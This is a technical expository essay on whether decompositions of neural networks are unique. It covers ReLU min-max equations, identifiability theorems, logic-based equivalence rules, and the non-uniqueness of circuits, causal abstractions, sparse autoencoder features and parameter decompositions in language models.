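All the equations in the previous section described one fixed network. Either the network's weights or the function they compute might still single out one of these equations. These are separate possibilities, because many different networks compute the same function.

### What the weights determine

The tree algorithm of Snyder and Vishwanath returns one equation once the analyst has chosen the cut layer, the list of gate patterns, and whether the maximum or the minimum comes first in each round.

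Two common changes to the weights do not affect that equation. Reordering the neurons in a layer only changes the order of the terms inside each maximum and minimum. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights and constant by a positive number λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ. The output stays the same because R(λz) = λR(z). In the equation, a neuron with outgoing weight a, gate m and value z contributes a·m·z before rescaling and (a/λ)·m·(λz) after, which are equal. Since λ is positive, a keeps its sign, so the gate stays under the same operation.

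The weights therefore fix the equation once the analyst has settled these conventions.

### One function, two equations

The function does not fix it. Consider the networks

R(1 − R(1 − x)) and R(x) − R(x − 1).

Both give 0 for negative inputs, x between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger inputs. The first has two hidden layers with one neuron each, and the second has one hidden layer with two neurons. With the maximum first, the algorithm turns them into

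max(0, min(1, x)) and max( min(0, 1 − x), min(x, 1) ).

The second equation contains a leaf, 1 − x, that the first does not.

The groups also differ when the minimum comes first. The second network's equation is then min( max(0, x), max(1 − x, 1) ), whose two component regions meet at 1. The first network's equation doesn't change, because a layer with a single neuron allows only one order, and its regions meet at 0. The input 0.5 is therefore grouped with 2 in the first network and with −1 in the second, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

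The length of the equation can also change. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give two networks that both compute max(0, 6x − 5). After merging nested maxima, the algorithm gives five leaves for one and three for the other:

| Network | Min-max equation |
|---|---|
| R( R(4x − 3) + R(2x − 1) − 1 ) | max(0, −1, 4x − 4, 2x − 2, 6x − 5) |
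| R( 3R(2x − 1) − 2 ) | max(0, −2, 6x − 5) |

### Rules that connect all networks with the same function

The situation is simpler for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of R. Zhang and Bölcskei cite an earlier proof that, apart from the order of the neurons, such networks have only one source of redundancy, the identity tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). It means that reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, and this never involves more than one hidden layer.

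Rules that act on one layer at a time cannot be enough for ReLU networks, because they never change the number of layers, and the two networks at the start of this section have different numbers. Zhang and Bölcskei found a complete set of rules by translating networks into Łukasiewicz logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)
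¬x = 1 − x.

If x and y are only ever 0 or 1, these are the ordinary OR, AND and NOT.

The translation starts with networks with whole-number weights and inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. It first replaces each neuron with one or more neurons that cut off their output at 1 as well as at 0. It then writes a formula for each new neuron. For example, a neuron that computes x − y, cut off at 0 and 1, becomes x ⊙ ¬y. Substituting these formulas into one another, layer by layer, gives a formula for the whole network.

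At this point a theorem that C. C. Chang proved in the 1950s applies. If two formulas have the same truth value for every input, a finite series of steps leads from one to the other, and each step uses one of a short list of axioms. Most of the axioms are familiar, such as x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x. The most interesting one is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x.

Here x ⊙ ¬y is the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't. Adding that amount to y gives the larger of the two numbers, and swapping x and y gives the same result. Zhang and Bölcskei call this a deep symmetry because it can rearrange several layers at once.

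Deriving R(y − x) + R(x) from R(x − y) + R(y) requires this axiom. Both networks compute max(x, y) when x and y lie between 0 and 1. Their min-max equations are max(0, x − y, x, y) and max(0, y − x, x, y), so each has a leaf that the other lacks.

The main theorem covers networks in which every hidden neuron is on for some inputs, off for others, and has at least one nonzero outgoing weight, and in which no two neurons in a layer do the same calculation. Two such networks compute the same function exactly when one network's formula can be rewritten as the other's using the axioms. Additional axioms for multiplying by fractions or real numbers extend the result to arbitrary weights and to inputs from any bounded box.

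This is a complete account of how networks with the same function can differ, but it does not select one of them. Ordinary logic has standard forms that are unique up to the order of their terms, while Zhang and Bölcskei describe their form as "highly non-unique". They accept this to preserve the network's layers. Keeping the layers also means that some intermediate steps of a derivation produce layered arrangements of formulas that cannot be read back as ReLU networks. The theorem guarantees a finite derivation, but it may be long. Since testing whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete, as Stargalla and colleagues proved, a fast general method is unlikely.

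### When the function determines the weights

For some architectures, the function nearly always determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling, so it also determines the equation.

For networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that the weights with this property are dense, meaning that some of them lie arbitrarily close to any given weights. Apart from simple changes such as merging duplicate neurons, only one other kind of redundancy exists. It comes from the identity R(z) − R(−z) = z. For example, these two networks compute the same function:

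R(x + y − 2) + R(−x − 1) + R(−y − 1) − 6
R(2 − x − y) + R(x + 1) + R(y + 1) − 10

The second network reverses all three neurons, so each is on where it used to be off. Reversing a neuron changes the output by the affine function z. Here the three changes add up to the constant −4, which the new output constant cancels.

The min-max equation does not change. With every gate off, the first network gives the leaf −6. With every gate on, the second gives (2 − x − y) + (x + 1) + (y + 1) − 10, which is also −6. The other seven gate settings match in the same way, so both equations are the maximum of the same eight leaves.

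The same argument works for any one-hidden-layer network in which every neuron affects the output and no two neurons switch at the same inputs. The function bends wherever a neuron switches, and the size of the bend gives the neuron's contribution. Two such networks with the same function can therefore differ only by reordering, rescaling and reversals, none of which affects the equation. So the function fixes the min-max equation for these networks once the analyst has chosen which operation comes first. The two networks for max(x, y) are consistent with this because they agree only on the unit square. At x = 1 and y = −1, their outputs are 2 and 1.

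With a second hidden layer there are more exceptions. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, classify networks with two hidden layers in which the first has at least two neurons but no more neurons than there are inputs. They exclude weights with special coincidences. For all other weights, no different network of the same architecture computes the same function, apart from reordering and rescaling, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

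- A neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative constant, so it is always off.
- A neuron in that layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive constant, so it is always on.
- One neuron in the first hidden layer has positive weights to every neuron in the second, while all the other weights into the second layer, and its constants, are negative.

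In the third case, the second layer hides where the first-layer neuron switches. For example,

R( R(x) − R(y) − 1 ) = R( R(x − 0.5) − R(y) − 0.5 ).

The output is positive only where x is greater than 1. The first neuron can turn on at either 0 or 0.5 without changing the output, as long as the second layer's constant compensates. But the min-max equations differ, because the leaf is −1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

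Gegenfurtner and colleagues also estimate how common these exceptions are when the weights are drawn at random from a ball. Their formulas imply that the function determines the weights in 37.5% to 76.6% of draws when each hidden layer has two neurons, and in 99.0% to 99.5% when each has ten. But training does not choose weights at random, so trained networks may be exceptions more or less often.

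Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three-layer networks in which the function computed by each pair of neighbouring layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine its weights. Checking a deeper network two layers at a time is therefore not enough to show that its function determines its weights.

All these results about two or more hidden layers compare networks of the same architecture. An analyst who has only the function could still choose a different architecture and get a different equation.

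### Conventions that leave only one answer

Another approach is to construct the equation from the function without using the weights. The lattice form in the previous section works this way. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a controller that keeps a satellite pointed in the right direction.

The function that is 0, then x, then 1 as x increases has the lattice form max(min(0, 1), min(x, 1)), which simplifies to max(0, min(x, 1)). This form is the same whichever of the two networks computed the function.

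The disadvantage is that the formula can be very long. In their earlier work on extracting formulas, Zhang and Bölcskei considered a sawtooth function with 2ˢ affine pieces, which a network can compute with two neurons in each of s stages. A method based on the lattice form, which uses only the function, produces a logical formula whose length grows at least as fast as 8ˢ. For ten stages, 8ˢ is about a billion.

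#### The smallest difference of convex functions

A function that is a difference g − h of two maxima of affine functions can be written that way with infinitely many choices of g and h. Brandenburg and colleagues can sometimes single out one smallest version by fixing where g and h may bend. Both g and h are convex, meaning they only bend upward.

The two-neuron network N(x) = −0.5 + R(x) − 2R(x − 1) shows why this works. Its slope increases by 1 at x = 0 and decreases by 2 at x = 1. If g and h may bend only at these two points, every possible pair has the form

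g(x) = −0.5 + (1 + s)·R(x) + r·R(x − 1)
h(x) = s·R(x) + (2 + r)·R(x − 1)

with s and r at least zero, up to adding the same affine function to both. On a plot with axes s and r, the possible pairs fill a quadrant. Its only corner is s = r = 0, which removes every unnecessary bend. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that if the set of possible pairs has only one corner, that corner is the unique smallest difference. This is the case for every network with one hidden layer, and also for the function that returns the median of its inputs.

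With more hidden layers, the choice of where to allow bends can determine the answer. Take max(0, min(x, y)), which bends upward along the positive x and y axes and downward along the diagonal between them. No convex function bends only along the two positive half-axes, so g has to bend somewhere else as well. Two choices for the additional bends lead to different results:

| Additional bends allowed | g | h |
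|---|---|---|
| Along the negative x and y axes | R(x) + R(y) | max(0, x, y) |
| Along the other half of the diagonal | max(x, y, x + y) | max(x, y) |

Each row gives the unique smallest difference for its choice of bends. The second is smaller, with five affine pieces instead of seven, but a search limited to the first set of bends would not find it.

#### Decision diagrams

For functions with yes-or-no inputs, a convention makes the decision diagram unique. The analyst fixes the order for testing the inputs, then merges identical parts of the diagram and removes any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place, until no more simplification is possible. The computer scientist Randal Bryant proved in 1986 that each function has only one fully simplified diagram for a given order.

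A different order can give a very different diagram. The diagram for (a AND b) OR (c AND d) needs four questions in the order a, b, c, d, but six in the order a, c, b, d. With ten such pairs, it needs 20 questions if each pair is kept together, but 2,046 if the first member of every pair comes before any second member.

This uniqueness does not carry over to the decision trees in the previous section, which test affine functions of the input. Bryant's theorem assumes that every combination of test results can occur, but in the two-neuron network no input is both below 0 and at least 1. A diagram could therefore assign any output to that combination and still compute the same function.

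#### AND interactions

A third convention splits the output for one particular input into the effects of groups of input variables. Let v(S) be the network's output when the variables in the group S keep their actual values and all others take fixed baseline values. In an image, for example, one could replace every pixel outside S with grey. The Harsanyi interaction of a group, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is

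I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where the sum runs over all groups T contained in S, including the empty group and S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. Each interaction works like an AND, because it contributes only if every variable in its group keeps its actual value. For every S, the interactions of all groups contained in S add up to v(S), and no other set of numbers has this property.

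The interactions are unique only for a given baseline. For the function min(x, y) at the input x = 2, y = 3, two baselines give

| Baseline for both variables | Nothing kept | I({x}) | I({y}) | I({x, y}) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

With a baseline of 0, the whole output comes from x and y acting together. Changing the baseline to 4, while keeping the same function and input, gives each variable an effect of its own as well.

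Researchers disagree about whether these interactions are concepts that a network uses. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) treats them as concepts, and *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) examines the question. The formula cannot answer this, because every function has interactions, including one computed by a network with random weights, and one can calculate them without looking at any neurons. It would be more informative to find that a few interactions account for nearly all of a trained network's output, or that separately trained networks share the same large ones, since the formula guarantees neither. But even these findings would describe how the output depends on the input variables, not which steps the network takes.

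### Functions that group their own inputs

Some functions determine how their inputs group together, so no one needs to choose an order, a baseline or a place to bend.

#### Gorman's theorem

The economist W. M. Gorman studied this in 1968 for functions that describe how much people value combinations of goods. A group of inputs is separable if the other inputs never change how its settings rank. If one setting of the group gives a higher output than another, it must do so whatever values the other inputs have. One can then write the function as

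F = G(f(inputs in the group), other inputs),

where G always increases with f. The group affects the output through a single number.

Gorman's theorem applies if F is continuous, each input can take any value in some interval, and changing any input can change the output whatever values the others take. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their overlap and the two remaining parts are also separable, and F combines the overlap and the two remaining parts by adding one function of each. The separable groups therefore fit into a single tree. At each branching point, either functions of the individual branches are added together, or no set of two or more branches, short of all of them, forms a separable group.

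For example, let

F(x, y, z) = L(x + y) + z,

where L(t) is t for positive t and t/2 for negative t. A ReLU network can compute this, since L(t) = R(t) − R(−t)/2. The inputs x and y form a separable group because they matter only through x + y. To test x and z, compare two settings:

| Value of y | F with x = 3, z = 0 | F with x = 0, z = 2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | First setting |
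| −10 | −3.5 | −3 | Second setting |

Since y changes the ranking, x and z are not a group, and by symmetry neither are y and z. Every network that computes F therefore has the same tree, in which x and y join first and z joins afterward. If L(t) were t, the function would be x + y + z, every pair would be separable, and the tree would have one branching point with three equal branches.

The tree fixes the inner function only up to an invertible rescaling, as with Wetzel's neurons. For example, the inner function could be (x + y)³ instead of x + y if the outer function first took the cube root.

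The partial derivatives of a smooth function can rule out some factorizations. If F = g(f(x, y), z, w), the derivatives of F with respect to x and y share a factor from g, which cancels in their ratio, so the ratio cannot depend on z or w. *PDE constraints on smooth hierarchical functions computed by neural networks* (2020) uses conditions on derivatives to characterize the functions that networks with a given tree shape can compute.

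Many ReLU networks fail Gorman's last condition, because an input can stop mattering when a neuron switches off. For example, in min(x, y, z), both {x, y} and {y, z} meet a weaker version of separability, in which G may stay level instead of increasing, but the function is not a rescaled sum. When x = z = 1, raising y from 5 to 6 has no effect, but when x = z = 7, it raises the output. In a rescaled sum, that change would affect the output in both cases or in neither. Gorman's theorem therefore doesn't cover the combining rule of a min-max equation.

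#### Ashenhurst's theorem

Robert Ashenhurst, who worked on switching circuits in the 1950s, proved a similar result for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. It requires only that every input sometimes affect the output. A group of inputs counts as a unit if a single yes-or-no value can summarize it.

To check this, one makes a table with a column for each setting of the group and a row for each setting of the other inputs. The group is a unit exactly when the table has at most two different columns. Take (a XOR b) AND c, where a XOR b means that exactly one of a and b is true. For the group {a, b} the table is

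| | a=0, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are only two different columns, so one value, a XOR b, is enough. For the group {a, c} the table is

| | a=0, c=0 | a=0, c=1 | a=1, c=0 | a=1, c=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This table has three different columns, so a single yes-or-no value can't replace a and c. The group {b, c} fails in the same way, which leaves only one tree.

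If two units overlap and neither contains the other, Ashenhurst's theorem implies that their parts combine through AND, OR or XOR, possibly with some values negated. These operations can be bracketed in any way, just as addition can in Gorman's theorem. In a AND b AND c, for instance, any two of the inputs form a unit. The tree is therefore unique, except that one can negate an intermediate value and undo the negation at the next step.

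Most functions have no such structure. In the majority vote of three inputs, for example, no two inputs form a unit. A function of ten yes-or-no inputs has a table with 1,024 entries, but if some group of two to nine inputs is a unit, two smaller tables with at most 516 entries in total describe the function completely. Only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions can be described this briefly. Trained networks do not compute random functions, but it would be surprising if a block of pixels affected an image classifier only through one number.

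Even where a tree exists, it differs from a min-max equation because its branches use separate sets of input variables, whereas each component of the digit circuits can depend on every pixel.

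## Do methods used on language models face the same choice?

Researchers take language models apart by looking for a small part of the network that does a particular job, matching the network to an algorithm, or splitting its internal values or weights into simpler pieces. Most of these methods are not meant to produce an equation that is exact on every input. Each has its own test of success, and the analyst has a choice only if more than one decomposition can pass it.

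### Many circuits in one small network

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that gives the same answers as the whole network when everything else is removed. The analyst first finds a circuit and then describes what each of its neurons computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these two steps lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

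Their first network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. To interpret a circuit, they assigned a logic gate such as AND or OR to each neuron. An interpretation was valid if each neuron's values could be divided into "true" and "false" in a way that matched its gate, and if each gate followed from the gates in the layer before. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

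A hand-made network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer holds p = 2a + b and q = a + 2b. The second holds s and s − 1, where s = (p + q)/3, and the output is R(s) − 2R(s − 1). Since s equals a + b, the output is a XOR b.

| a, b | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
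| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If values above 1.5 count as true for both p and q, then p stands for a, q stands for b, and the second layer computes a OR b and a AND b. If p instead counts as true above 0.5 and q above 2.5, then p already stands for a OR b, q already stands for a AND b, and the second layer only passes them on. Both interpretations fit all four inputs, but they differ in which layer computes the OR.

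Larger networks had more interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but the effect leveled off after four gates.

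Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last hidden layers were three neurons wide, and this final part alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers could connect to any of these. None of these networks is close to a language model in size or task. They accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that someone would then have to explain why.

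### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses a stricter test. The analyst starts with an algorithm and proposes which neurons hold each of its intermediate variables. The analyst then runs the network on one input, replaces the values of those neurons with their values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the "interchange intervention accuracy".

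Both interpretations of the hand-made network fail this test. If a = b = 0 and p is set to 1, its value for a = 0 and b = 1, then under the second interpretation the OR is true and the AND is false, so the output should be 1, but it is 1/3. The first interpretation handles this swap correctly if one rounds the output, but fails on another. If a = 0 and b = 1, and p is set to 2, its value for a = 1 and b = 0, then a and b should both count as true and the output should be 0, but it is 2/3.

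In trained networks, many candidates passed even this test. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons, including some for each algorithm. In the experiment with wider layers, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

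#### What happens when any map is allowed

A language model may spread one piece of information over many neurons. Analysts therefore often apply an invertible map to a layer's values, swap some of the resulting numbers, and map everything back. Choosing the map involves the same freedom as replacing the numbers at the cut layer with mixtures of them. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

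Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test excludes almost nothing. If the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts.
- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
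- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one list of values.
- The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Each input produces different values in a layer, so the map can identify the input and compute the variable from it. After a swap, the inverse map can produce values that make the remaining layers give the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

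The second assumption can fail in a ReLU network. For example, in the two-neuron network −0.5 + R(x) − 2R(x − 1), both neurons output zero for every negative input. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the assumption holds for almost all random starting weights in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from different stages of training. The task was to complete sentences about two people. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the answer is Juana. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second.

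With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, the accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the training of a model with 410 million weights, even though the model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. Even models with random weights reached 100%. These models do not carry out the algorithm, so the match must come from the map.

In practice, complex maps did not match every algorithm. On a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Two of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried gave nearly perfect results in every layer of the trained network. A third, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it, stayed near 50%. Further experiments suggested that the map was not powerful enough.

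#### Restricting the map

Linear maps gave more believable results on the sentence task. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But restricting the maps to linear ones can also determine the conclusion. On the vector task, the intermediate variables seemed much harder to find in the third layer when the maps were linear, but this difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

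Several studies have found information that language models store non-linearly, so a linear map may also miss some of what a model stores. Sutter and colleagues say their results make linear maps seem more plausible, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, the analyst has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this.

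Testing on unfamiliar inputs can also expose a bad match. The non-linear map had low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. Testing it on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this.

### Sparse autoencoders depend on size and chance

A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of values in one layer as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern, or feature, has a strength that is zero for most inputs. Training balances a small approximation error against a small number of active features. The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary and then describes each feature from the texts that activate it.

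Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique and complete, and its members do not divide into smaller features.

To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The error fell if a feature supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if it repeated information already there. They found features of both kinds. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

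The larger dictionaries were therefore more complete, but many of their features could be divided. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the patterns in a dictionary of 49,152 features from 2,304 smaller parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the patterns, so these divisions are approximate.

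One of their examples shows why a larger dictionary may combine features that should stay separate. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. Six features can describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active at a time. Training rewards using few active features at once, so it favors the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them. The model's internal values are the same in both cases.

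#### Different starting weights

Even with a fixed dictionary size, the result depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize the overall cosine similarity within pairs. This measure is 1 for two patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 both for the pattern that detects it and for the pattern it adds to the output.

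| Model | Features in each dictionary | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | about 131,000 | 30% |

Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single autoencoder. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. These unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An analyst who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss such a feature.

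How much the autoencoders disagree depends partly on their design. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Older autoencoders, which penalize the total strength of the active features instead of fixing their number, also agreed more. Earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement for that type on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

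Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. Some runs may have stopped at worse solutions than others, so the disagreement does not prove that several dictionaries are equally good. An analyst who has trained only one dictionary cannot tell whether it is one of the worse ones.

### Splitting the weights

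Autoencoders describe the values that a network computes. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights that compute them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, put all of a network's weights into one long list θ and write it as a sum

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component P is a list of the same length, so it can involve neurons in every layer. Braun and colleagues ask for three properties. Faithfulness means the components add up to the original weights. Minimality means the network needs as few components as possible for each input. Simplicity means each component does as little computation as possible.

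Faithfulness alone leaves endless possibilities. Consider a layer that passes on two numbers, x and y, unchanged. One can split its weights into a component that passes on x and another that passes on y. One can also split them into components with the outputs

((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2) and ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2),

which also add up to (x, y). If only one of x and y is ever nonzero, the first split is better because each input needs only one component, while the second split always needs both. If x always equals either y or −y, the second split is better for the same reason. So minimality can settle the choice, but the answer depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

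Braun and colleagues' method estimates how much each component contributes to an output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original. The researchers tested it on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first had to compress a list of mostly zero inputs into fewer neurons and then restore it. The second computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. In all three, the method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

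These tests show that the three criteria can lead to the intended answer when there is one. But the method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a version that scales better and recovers the known mechanisms of small networks more accurately. The new version removes components at random, partly or completely, to learn which ones the network needs for a given input.

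#### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. It divided the model's 24 main weight tables into pieces, each of which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a multiple of one fixed pattern. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

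Their main addition was a stricter test, which requires that the pieces an input does not need be removable in any combination, including combinations that an optimization procedure selects to do the most damage. They justify it with a deliberately useless decomposition. It would have a separate component for every training example that reproduces the model's output on that example, plus one more component to make the sum correct. If the unneeded components were always removed together, this decomposition would look perfect, although it reveals as little about the model as the min-max equation that groups heartbeats by coin tosses. Removing only some of them would expose the problem, because those left in place would disturb the output.

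The stricter test appears to remove the dependence on dictionary size. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time. In transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

The pieces themselves were much less stable. For each piece in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar piece in a run with another seed, and averaged the similarities:

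| What they compared | Average similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns that the pieces write | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Patterns that the pieces read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The agreement is far above chance but lower than we would expect if every run had found the same mechanisms. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct set of mechanisms exists, and think it quite possible that many different sets are equally faithful to how the network works.

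The runs may also differ because each is imperfect. Using only the pieces each input needs, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The pieces also failed the removal test when the search for damaging combinations was long enough. A standard measure of the difference between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Better training might bring the runs closer together or show that several accurate decompositions exist, and the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

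### Does it matter if there are several answers?

One response is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because an explanation with one extra neuron may describe an entirely different algorithm and still deserve consideration. They suggest also requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. The removal test for language-model weights is a step in this direction, since it requires that the pieces left out make no difference in any combination.

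Another is to repeat the analysis and trust whatever stays the same. But results can be consistent in one respect and not in another. Transcoders, for example, were more consistent across seeds than pieces of weights were, but their features multiplied as the dictionary grew. Bushnaq and colleagues consider consistency across seeds desirable, but less important than whether the pieces reflect how the network computes its output.

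Several of these researchers also question whether uniqueness is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation of a network could be good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how their model predicts emoticons by editing one piece of its weights, without proving that the piece belongs to the only correct decomposition.

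This is less helpful when the aim is to show that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features would let researchers check claims such as "a model will never lie". If a third of the features in one dictionary are missing from eight others, not finding a feature for lying in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.

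## What makes one factorization better than another?

A factorization should be exact and short, with a combining rule and components that people can read. Retraining the network or rewriting it in an equivalent form should not change the factorization. It should also predict the effects of interventions on the network and recover any known structure. The 2020 equations do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, and improving an equation on one criterion often makes it worse on another.

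### Exactness

We can measure exactness by running the equation and the network on many inputs and recording the largest difference between their outputs, or the share of inputs on which their answers differ. A min-max equation built from a complete list of gate patterns is exact by construction, and so is the equation that sorts heartbeats by coin tosses. We can therefore use exactness to rule out equations, but not to choose among the exact ones.

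Approximate decompositions have the same problem. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, study classifiers of the form A(m₁(x), …, m_K(x)), with one component for each class. Each component is a copy of the network without some of its units. They set three conditions:

- The combined components may disagree with the network on at most 10% of inputs near the decision boundary. (In practice, these are the 20% of inputs where the network's two highest scores are closest.)
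- Any two components may have in common at most half of the units that they use between them.
- Each component must leave out at least 30% of the network.

On a text classifier with 14 categories, a standard pruning method disagreed with the network on only 1% of the inputs near the boundary, but its components shared 99% of their units, so it had found nearly the same component 14 times. Lee and colleagues' method met all three conditions on this classifier, with 5% disagreement and at most 36% overlap. It failed on a news classifier with four categories, where the disagreement was 21%, and on every image classifier they tried. These results also depend on the choice of thresholds. With a disagreement limit of 25%, the method would have passed on the news classifier, even with the margin they add for sampling error.

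The 2020 equations would fail the second and third conditions. Suppose a network has five neurons in its last hidden layer and 100 below it. Every first-round component contains all 100, so any two components share at least 95% of their neurons, and none leaves out more than 5% of the network. This is unsurprising, because Snyder and Vishwanath never claimed that their components were physically separate, but it means we need another criterion to distinguish their equation from the useless ones.

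### The size of the equation

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The first round of the ECG factorization has three components, so it looks very simple by the first measure. But counting treats a black box that contains most of a network as equal to a linear classifier, a weakness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. Measured in bits, the ECG equation is about as long as the network itself, because it still has to include all the lower layers.

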